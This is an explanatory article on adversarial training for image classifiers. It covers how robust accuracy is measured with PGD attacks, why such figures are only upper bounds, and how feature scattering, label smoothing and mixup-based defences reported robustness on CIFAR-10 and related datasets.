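# Feature scattering, mixup and label smoothing in adversarial training: does the reported robustness survive stronger white-box attacks?

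## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

An attack algorithm can make an otherwise accurate image classifier mistake a ship for a frog by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples, either instead of the clean originals or along with them.

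Around 2019 and 2020, several groups published variants of adversarial training that seemed to work far better than the standard method. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) perturbed whole batches of images by scattering their internal features. Other groups blended pairs of images and their labels, or trained on softened labels. The reported robustness was high, especially on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Other researchers then attacked many of the released networks with better methods and found adversarial examples that the original tests had missed. The reason lies in what robust accuracy is and how researchers measure it.

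### Adversarial examples and the threat model

A classifier turns an image into one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Take an image $x$ that the network correctly puts in class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for it as an image $x'$ with

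$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^{d},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. In words: a valid image, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, that the network gets wrong. The distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and each may move up or down by at most 8. Some papers write the limit as 8 and others as 0.031, which for practical purposes is the same thing.

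The limit is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker here wants any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) holds that defenders should assume the attacker knows completely how the defence works, as cryptographers do with their algorithms. In this white-box setting, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs or examples made on another network, but a network that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

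A stated threat model also makes a claim of robustness refutable. If the claim covers changes of up to 8/255, an attack that fools the network within that limit counts against it, but one that needs 20/255 does not. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely work under such limits, but they think a network that fails on these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. Random noise would be a much weaker test than an attack. They calculate that a million random trials have slightly under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

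### Adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the network's loss on a given image. The outer minimum is the training step, which changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The algorithm alternates between the two for each batch.

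Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 colour values, which shows whether a small increase in each value would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that is more than 8 from its value in the original image. The attack stops after a fixed number of steps, and the classifier labels the result. "PGD-20" means twenty steps. The older fast gradient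 sign method (FGSM) takes a single step from the clean image. A restart is another run from a new random point.

For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 under the limit of 8, and tested with 20 such steps.

PGD needs a loss to climb, and the usual choice is the one used in training. The network converts its logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class:

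$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The margin loss compares the correct class with its nearest rival:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

Except in ties, the margin loss is positive when the network is wrong and negative when it is right. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. Suppose there are three classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The answer is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.45, one rival 0.55 and the other 0, the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy may therefore choose the first image, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies. Papers often label PGD with the margin loss "CW" because the loss comes from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack.

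### Why the figure is only an upper bound

In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give this definition in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard of defences. They note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for these threat models even when the network has a single layer. Checking every permitted image is infeasible. Even if only whole numbers are allowed, each of the 3,072 colour values in an image can take up to 17 values within the limit, so the number of permitted images can be about 3,780 digits long.

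Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the error. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one, but the image is counted as robust either way. The count therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A figure of 50% under some attack means that the network fails on at least half the images, and the true figure could be 49% or 5%. Certified methods prove a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues find that it is often well below the actual robustness.

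A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network under several attacks. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. PGD with the margin loss and 30 steps left 46.8%. Seven-step PGD left 64.2% when the attacker had to make the examples on a separately trained copy of the network. The figures are consistent because each is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, so the lowest is the best estimate of it.

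The ceiling can be high because the attack is weak, or because the network's gradients are poor guides to adversarial examples that do exist, a property called gradient masking. The loss may be flat around the image and rise only near the edge of the permitted region, or it may slope towards a harmless local peak. In either case, PGD fails to find the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on some form of masking. With attacks designed to get around it, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

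Adversarial training can produce masking unintentionally. It lowers the network's loss on the images that the training attack finds. That loss can be low because there are no adversarial examples nearby, or because the shape of the loss surface keeps this particular attack from finding them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the result under an attack as a tractable surrogate for the true risk, and warn that models may end up optimised for the surrogate. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. This danger was common knowledge by the time of the defences discussed here, and Zhang and Wang themselves describe masking as a source of false robustness.

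### Restarts and the worst case per image

PGD starts from a random point, so two runs on the same network can fool different images, and combining their results incorrectly gives the wrong robust accuracy. The example here uses two runs on four test images, all of which the network classifies correctly when clean.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | 50% |
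| Run two | correct | correct | fooled | correct | 75% |
| Worst case per image | fooled | fooled | fooled | correct | 25% |

Someone who computes the accuracy of each run and reports the worse one will write down 50%. But the two runs together have produced adversarial examples for three of the four images, and a network with known adversarial examples on three images out of four has a robust accuracy of at most 25%. That is the correct figure. Write $c_{i,r}=1$ if image $i$ is still classified correctly after run $r$, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to report is

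$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{r} c_{i,r} \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \min_{r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,r}.$$

Accuracy that counts an image as robust only if it survives every run can never exceed the lowest accuracy from any single run. The gap between the two depends on how much the runs differ in which images they break. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count across different attacks as well as across runs, although they add that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same figure in practice. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, counts the same way and runs each later attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

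Restarts help because some adversarial examples are hard to reach from most starting points. If one run has a 1% chance of finding the example for a given image, a hundred independent runs have a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and a thousand will almost certainly find it. More runs don't help if masking leaves the attack no chance from any starting point.

The effect on real networks is moderate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% for their network under one run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% with 20 restarts. For the CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so his figure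 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and sampling could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. Testing more steps without adding restarts would have suggested that the attack had converged.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Two ingredients of the later defences come from ordinary image classification, where nobody had attackers in mind.

A normal training label puts a probability of 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other. Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, moves part of that probability to all classes equally. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $s$, the target for class $k$ becomes

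$$q_k = (1-s)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{s}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $s=0.5$, the correct class gets $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$ and each of the nine others gets 0.05. This is like keeping the true label half the time and drawing a label at random the other half. Label smoothing was meant to stop the network from becoming overconfident, and *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) reports a small gain of around 0.2% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A strength of 0.5 is high, and smoothing also changes the gradients that an attack follows.

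Mixup trains on blends. It takes two training images with their labels, draws a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = w\,x_i + (1-w)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = w\,y_i + (1-w)\,y_j,$$

with the labels written as lists of class probabilities. If $x_i$ is a frog, $x_j$ a truck and $w=0.7$, the network sees a frog with a faint truck over it and should answer 70% frog, 30% truck. According to *mixup* (2017), where the method originates, this pushes the network to behave linearly between training examples and so cuts down on erratic swings in its predictions away from them. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pairs blend, and as it goes to zero ordinary training returns.

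*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that mixup amounts to ordinary training on transformed images and labels with random perturbations that average to zero. An attacker picks the worst perturbation, and good behaviour under random ones does not guarantee much about that. Several groups thought mixup might help against adversarial examples, but this difference gives some reason for caution.

### The two baselines

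Two methods serve as baselines for the newer defences. One is standard adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues. It generates a PGD example from each training image, using cross-entropy as the loss, and trains the model on that example with the original label.

The second is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from the observation that a network can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the clean image already, or it may classify the clean image correctly with a decision boundary too close by. Their loss has a term for each:

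$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big].$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not they are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the second term as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two predictions. The attack inside TRADES therefore never uses the label. It has to start slightly off the clean image, because at the clean image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

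The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With $1/\lambda = 1$, the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues reached 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under PGD-20. With $1/\lambda = 6$, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and accuracy under PGD-20 rose to 56.61%. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only to 56.43%. The same network kept 81.24% accuracy under an attack that the paper lists as "C&W", so an attack with a familiar name isn't necessarily strong.

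Zhang and colleagues also ran their PGD-20 attack on Mądry and colleagues' network and measured 47.04% robust accuracy, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, where the attack used larger steps. The baselines for the newer claims are roughly 47% for standard adversarial training and 57% for TRADES, both under PGD-20.

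## How does feature scattering work, and what robustness did it report?

Zhang and Wang's feature scattering is adversarial training with a different attack. The standard attack perturbs each image to raise the loss on that image's label. Feature scattering instead perturbs all the images in a batch together, without using their labels, so that the network's outputs for the perturbed batch are far from its outputs for the clean batch.

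### Two complaints about label-guided perturbation

Their first complaint is label leaking, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 86% to 89% of FGSM images, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute its single step, so the perturbation contains information about the label, and the network can learn to use that information instead of the image itself. The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that didn't use the true label. The network then correctly classified 77.3% of clean images and 72% to 73% of perturbed ones.

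*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), however, reports label leaking even when the attack has no access to the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step examples. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) adds that it doesn't occur in training with PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues fits that account, since it did far worse on FGSM images than on clean ones. So label leaking is mainly a problem for one-step training. It therefore matters for feature scattering, which takes one step, but less for the standard baseline, which takes seven. Feature scattering was also not the first method to leave the label out of its attack, since TRADES had already done so.

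The second complaint is that standard attacks move each image toward a nearby decision boundary, regardless of where the other images are. Zhang and Wang argue that this tilts and shrinks the region of data that the network learns from, and that training on the distorted data hurts performance. They wanted perturbations that vary the data without drastically altering its overall structure, so they chose them for the batch as a whole. Their argument was a geometric intuition, and they left a rigorous analysis for later work.

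### The distance between two batches

To move a batch away from its clean version, the attack needs a measure of how far apart two batches are. It starts with pairs of images. Let $f(x)$ be the network's features for image $x$. In general these could come from any layer, but Zhang and Wang use the logits. The cost of matching clean image $i$ with perturbed image $j$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features:

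$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}.$$

The cost is 0 if the two lists of logits point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, so multiplying all of an image's logits by ten doesn't change its costs.

Optimal transport turns these pairwise costs into a distance between batches. Think of each of the $n$ clean images as a pile of sand of weight $1/n$, and of each perturbed image as a hole of the same size. A transport plan $T$ states how much sand goes from each pile to each hole, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every pile and fills every hole:

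$$D(X,X') = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \tfrac1n, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac1n.$$

The attack searches for the permitted perturbed batch $X'$ that maximizes this distance. Because the plan can match any clean image with any perturbed one, the distance depends on where the perturbed images lie as a group. For example, if the perturbation only swapped two images' logits, both images would have moved when measured individually. The transport distance would still be zero, because the plan could match each clean image with the other's perturbed version.

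Finding the cheapest plan exactly is a linear program, and it would have to be solved again for every training batch. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem much cheaper by adding an entropy term that favours spread-out plans. With a regularization strength $\gamma$, the solution has the form

$$T = \mathrm{diag}(a)\; e^{-C/\gamma}\; \mathrm{diag}(b),$$

where the exponential applies to each cost separately, and $a$ and $b$ are lists of scaling factors. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors by rescaling the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and so on in turn, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains. The strength in feature scattering is 0.01.

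### How the plan couples the images in a batch

Take a batch of two frogs and a truck, with these made-up costs:

| | Perturbed frog 1 | Perturbed frog 2 | Perturbed truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Clean frog 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Clean truck | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With $\gamma = 0.01$, a cost of 0.02 becomes $e^{-2} = 0.135$, a cost of 0.03 becomes $e^{-3} = 0.050$, and a cost of 0.90 becomes practically zero. Scaling every row to a sum of one third gives the plan:

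| | Perturbed frog 1 | Perturbed frog 2 | Perturbed truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog 1 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Clean frog 2 | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Clean truck | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The columns already sum to one third as well, so the algorithm can stop. Less symmetrical costs would take more rounds.

The attack now needs the gradient of the distance with respect to each perturbed image. It computes the plan first and then holds it fixed while it differentiates the costs. (For the distance with its entropy term this loses nothing at the optimum, because a small change in the best plan has no first-order effect on the minimum.) For the first frog, the gradient is

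$$\nabla_{x'_1} D \approx 0.244\,\nabla C_{11} + 0.090\,\nabla C_{21}.$$

About 73% of the weight goes to moving perturbed frog 1 away from its own clean version, and 27% goes to moving it away from the other clean frog. The truck has no neighbours, so the attack moves it only away from its own clean version.

Without the entropy term, the optimal plan for this batch would match every image with itself, and the two frogs would not influence each other. The coupling here comes entirely from the Sinkhorn approximation. An exact plan can also couple different images, but only if a perturbed image lies closer to another image's clean version than to its own and the plan matches the two. With an entropy strength of 0.01, images share noticeable weight only if their transport costs differ by no more than a few hundredths. A batch of 60 CIFAR-10 images holds about six of each class, and a trained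 network gives images of one class similar logits, so most of the sharing should occur within classes.

### One training step

The released training code, *attack_methods.py*, puts these pieces together for each batch:

1. Add random noise to every image, up to the permitted limit.
2. Compute the logits for the clean batch and for the noisy batch, on a copy of the current network.
3. Build the cost matrix, find the transport plan and compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the noisy images.
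4. Move every colour value by one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to the permitted limit and to valid colours.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's predictions for these images and their smoothed labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

The noise in step 1 has the same purpose as the slightly displaced start in TRADES.

Labels appear only in step 5. The loss covers only the perturbed images, so clean images affect the weight update only through the attack. Step 4 takes a single attack step, though the code allows more. Standard adversarial training computes seven attack gradients for each weight update, so feature scattering saves most of that work, even with the extra computation for the transport plan.

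### Why this is no longer a minimax problem

In the minimax problem of Mądry and colleagues, the attack raises the same loss that the weight update lowers. Feature scattering has two different objectives. If $q_i$ is the smoothed label of image $i$, then its problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n \sum_i L(\theta, x^*_i, q_i) \qquad \text{where} \qquad X^* = \arg\max_{X'} D_\theta(X, X'),$$

and every image in $X'$ stays within the permitted limit. The attack maximizes $D$, and the update minimizes $L$ at whatever images the attack returns. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimization: one problem contains the solution of another, and the two may have different objectives. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) describes adversarial training in general in this way, with a training loss and a separate attack objective. The minimax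 problem is the special case in which the attack tries to maximize the training loss itself, as *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out.

The difference affects what a low training loss can guarantee. If an attack always found the perturbation with the highest loss, a low loss on the perturbed images would mean a low loss on every permitted version of those training images. PGD doesn't always find that perturbation, but it does search for it. In feature scattering, even a perfect inner search would return the batch whose logits are farthest from those of the clean batch, and other permitted images could have a much higher loss.

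Maximizing the cosine cost can favor a perturbation that doesn't cause an error over one that does. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the clean image has logits (2, 1, 0). One perturbation changes them to (3, 0, 0), which makes the network more certain of the right answer. Another changes them to (1.4, 1.6, 0), which makes the network wrong. The cosine cost is 0.106 for the first perturbation and 0.074 for the second, so an attack that maximizes this cost would choose the first. In a batch, the other images would add their own terms, but those don't depend on the correct label either.

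*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that the attacker and defender should have separate objectives, so using them is not a mistake in itself. The defender can reasonably minimize cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the classification error. The attacker should maximize a lower bound on the error, which cross-entropy is not. The paper's attacker maximizes the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one. If the largest such margin is not positive, no adversarial example exists for that image. Feature scattering's transport distance has no comparable link to errors, so the model may classify an image correctly when the distance is large or misclassify it when the distance is small.

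In the minimax problem, Danskin's theorem lets the training algorithm treat the worst-case image as fixed when it computes the gradient for the weights, but only because both levels share one objective. When the objectives differ, as in feature scattering's bilevel problem, the exact gradient has another term for how the perturbed images change with the weights. The feature scattering code omits this term by treating the perturbed images as fixed, so it is a heuristic for the bilevel problem.

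Zhang and Wang also stated a theorem that their method adds a penalty coupling all the images in a batch, but the conference's reviewers agreed that the theorem was meaningless because the paper never defined "coupled". The argument for the method therefore depends on its measured results.

### What Zhang and Wang reported

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang used a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels per layer. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, in batches of 60. The training attack took one step within the usual limit of 8/255. They set the label smoothing strength to 0.5 without tuning it and looked at other values afterwards.

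The released test script, *fs_eval.py*, runs PGD from one random start with 20 steps of size 2, using either cross-entropy or the margin loss. The paper also reports 100-step versions of both. For comparison, Zhang and Wang ran the same attacks on a network that they had trained with standard adversarial training. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Feature scattering |
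|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 85.7 | 90.0 |
| PGD-20 | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| PGD-100 | 44.8 | 68.6 |
| Margin-loss PGD-20 | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Margin-loss PGD-100 | 45.4 | 60.6 |

Feature scattering's gain of 25.6 points under PGD-20 was unusually large. Its accuracy was also about 14 points higher than TRADES had reached under its own 20-step attack, and 5 points higher than TRADES on clean images, even though feature scattering used only one attack step in training.

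Switching PGD-100 from cross-entropy to the margin loss barely changed accuracy on the standard network but lowered it by another 8 points on the feature scattering network. Reviewers asked about this gap. Zhang and Wang extended the attacks to 1,000 steps, which left 66.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 58.8% with the margin loss. Each figure is the lowest accuracy from five complete runs, so counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly in every run would give the same or lower accuracy. Zhang and Wang attributed the gap that remained under the longer attacks to their training attack, which takes one step and ignores labels.

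The paper reports results on two more datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, in which the network has to recognize a digit. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Both use the limit of 8/255, and the accuracies are again in percent:

| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, feature scattering | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.9 | 96.2 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
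| PGD-20 | 47.9 | 62.9 | 22.6 | 47.2 |
| PGD-100 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 22.3 | 46.2 |
| Margin-loss PGD-100 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 23.0 | 30.6 |

Feature scattering leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the attack. On SVHN, it leads by 15 points under PGD-20, 6 under PGD-100 and 3.5 under margin-loss PGD-100. On CIFAR-100, 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD hardly change the lead, but the margin loss cuts it from about 24 points to under 8.

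### What the ablations show

In their first ablation, Zhang and Wang compared three ways of perturbing the CIFAR-10 training images and left the rest of the recipe unchanged, to see how much the choice of perturbation contributes. Accuracy under PGD-20 was about 30% with random noise, about 56% with a supervised perturbation, which uses the true label, and 70.5% with feature scattering, which doesn't use labels. By this measure, the direction of the perturbation matters a great deal.

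A second comparison kept the label-free attack and changed only the matching between clean and perturbed images. Identity matching compares each perturbed image only with its own clean version. Uniform matching compares it equally with every clean image in the batch, regardless of similarity. Both gave about 57% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 70.5% for the transport plan. Identity matching did little better than the supervised perturbation, so if the scores are reliable, almost all of the improvement over the supervised version came from the transport plan rather than from leaving out the label.

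Another test, which Zhang and Wang ran at a reviewer's suggestion, supports the same conclusion. They ran adversarial training with an attack that aimed at a random class, which also avoids leaking the true label. The resulting network's accuracy was 49.9% under PGD-100 and 48.5% under the margin-loss version, only 3 to 5 points higher than the standard network's.

Accuracy under PGD-100 also rose with batch size, from 58.7% with batches of 40 images to 62.7% with 50 and 68.4% with 60, and then levelled off. Zhang and Wang attribute the gain to easier matching in larger batches. This is plausible, since a larger batch gives each image more neighbours, but batch size also changes the number and noisiness of the weight updates, and the test doesn't separate these effects.

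Label smoothing had a large effect too. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100, in percent, for several smoothing strengths:

| Smoothing strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.8 | 46.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Feature scattering | 35.3 | 56.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |

Without label smoothing, feature scattering does 9.5 points worse than standard adversarial training, but with a smoothing strength of 0.5 it does 22 points better. The same smoothing adds only about a point to the standard method. Zhang and Wang call smoothing necessary for their model, arguing that because scattering makes the features more diffuse, the labels should be too, much as mixup blends labels along with images. They also say that training with a one-step attack is weaker than training with the standard method's seven steps, which would explain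 the poor result without smoothing.

But smoothing may instead have made the network harder for PGD to attack without removing the adversarial examples, which would also explain the numbers. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that label smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks but gives no real or stable robustness, and that attacks succeed against it with larger steps, restarts and different starting points. That paper studies smoothing in general, so it doesn't show how much of feature scattering's 33-point rise is real.

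The ablations can't settle it either, because Zhang and Wang scored every variant with the same family of attacks. Each score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound may be closer for some variants than for others. The transport plan's 70.5%, against 57% for identity matching, could mean that it removed adversarial examples that identity matching left in place. It could also mean that both networks have equally many, but the second network's gradients lead PGD away from more of them. Using the same attacks on every variant makes the comparison fair only if they work equally well on all of them.

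Stronger attacks on each variant are needed to separate the two explanations. The code release, *Feature-Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), includes one reference network trained on CIFAR-10. Other researchers could attack the complete method directly, and later did so with much greater success, but they would have to train the ablation variants themselves.

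## How do mixup-based defences work, and what robustness did they report?

Zhang and Wang justified their heavy label smoothing by comparing it with mixup. Other groups built defences on mixup itself. These defences differ in what they blend, and in whether they blend it during training or when the trained network classifies an image.

| Method | What it blends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixup | Two clean images and their labels | Training |
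| Interpolated adversarial training | Pairs of clean images and pairs of perturbed images, with their labels | Training |
| Adversarial interpolation training | One image's features with another's, through a small perturbation, plus a changed label | Training |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | An image and an exaggerated adversarial version of it, with two softened labels | Training |
| Mixup inference | The image to classify and other clean images | Classification |

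### Plain mixup and small perturbations

Plain mixup involves no attack at all, so it isn't obvious why it should help against one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, prove that the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss. (They are not the group behind TRADES.)

The proof begins by removing the blended labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss for "70% frog, 30% truck" is 0.7 times the loss for "frog" plus 0.3 times the loss for "truck". Averaged over all pairs, mixup therefore has the same loss as a scheme that keeps the label $y_i$ and moves image $x_i$ part of the way towards a random training image $r$:

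$$\tilde{x} = x_i + (1-w)(r - x_i).$$

The weight $w$ now follows a distribution that favours values near 1. If mixup draws its weights uniformly, the average move in the new scheme is one third of the way to $r$.

*MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* also connects mixup to adversarial training, showing that, under two mild conditions, mixup converges to a kind of training that moves images towards other classes and keeps their original labels. This training is adversarial only in a loose sense, because it doesn't search for the worst direction.

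Next, Zhang, Deng and colleagues use a second-order approximation of the loss for small moves. The mixup loss becomes the ordinary loss plus penalties on the slope of the network's output in the average direction of the moves, on the squared slope, and on the curvature. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are piecewise linear, so their curvature term is zero almost everywhere.

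The last step compares these penalties with the effect of an attack. Take a two-class linear classifier $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$, and let $g$ be the probability it gives to class 1. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\eta$ moves the output by $\eta\|\theta\|$ towards the wrong answer, and to second order the loss becomes

$$\ell + \eta\,|g-y|\,\|\theta\| + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g(1-g)\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

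An attack thus adds a slope term and a squared-slope term, as mixup does. For classifiers that get the training images right, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as this approximate adversarial loss, averaged over the images, for perturbations of length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values and

$$\varepsilon = R\,c\;\mathbb{E}[1-w], \qquad R = \min_i \big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i)\big|.$$

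Here $c$ is a lower bound on the root mean square of the values in any training image. $R$ is small if the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the image for even one training image. The result also covers changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per colour value, because no such change is longer than $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A second theorem extends the result to ReLU networks.

In a small experiment on 100 random points with ten coordinates each, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that $R$ rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. With $c = 0.5$ and uniform mixup weights, the value after training gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.010$, or 2.6/255, about a third of the usual limit. But $R$ is a minimum over all training examples, so it could easily be much smaller for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

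The bound also cannot reach zero, because blended labels are uncertain. With two equally common classes and uniform weights, the average mixup loss is 0.25 even if the model predicts every blended label perfectly. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so an average adversarial loss of 0.25 is compatible with errors on roughly a third of the images.

The theorem limits the size of the perturbation but not the number of attack steps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues present it as an explanation of robustness to single-step attacks because attacks with such small perturbations tend to use one step. They leave open whether mixup combined with adversarial training could withstand PGD. To test robustness, they trained one network with mixup and one without on SVHN, and attacked both with FGSM on 1,000 test images. The mixup network did better, but they did not attack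 either network with PGD. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) regard plain mixup as not robust to multi-step attacks, and neither the theorem nor the FGSM test contradicts this. They also regard manifold mixup, which blends a network's internal features instead of its input images, as not robust to these attacks.

### Interpolated adversarial training

If mixup alone can't withstand PGD, an obvious remedy is to also train on PGD examples. Lamb and colleagues did this in 2019 with interpolated adversarial training. Each training step computes two losses, one on blends of clean images and one on blends of images that an attack has already perturbed.

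Lamb and colleagues wanted to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses while keeping its robustness. On CIFAR-10, they reported that adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%, and that interpolated adversarial training brought it back down to 6.45%. They claimed only about the same robustness as before, a much smaller claim than Zhang and Wang's. Lamb and colleagues also tested plain mixup against FGSM and other attacks, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues cite those tests as part of the motivation for their theorem.

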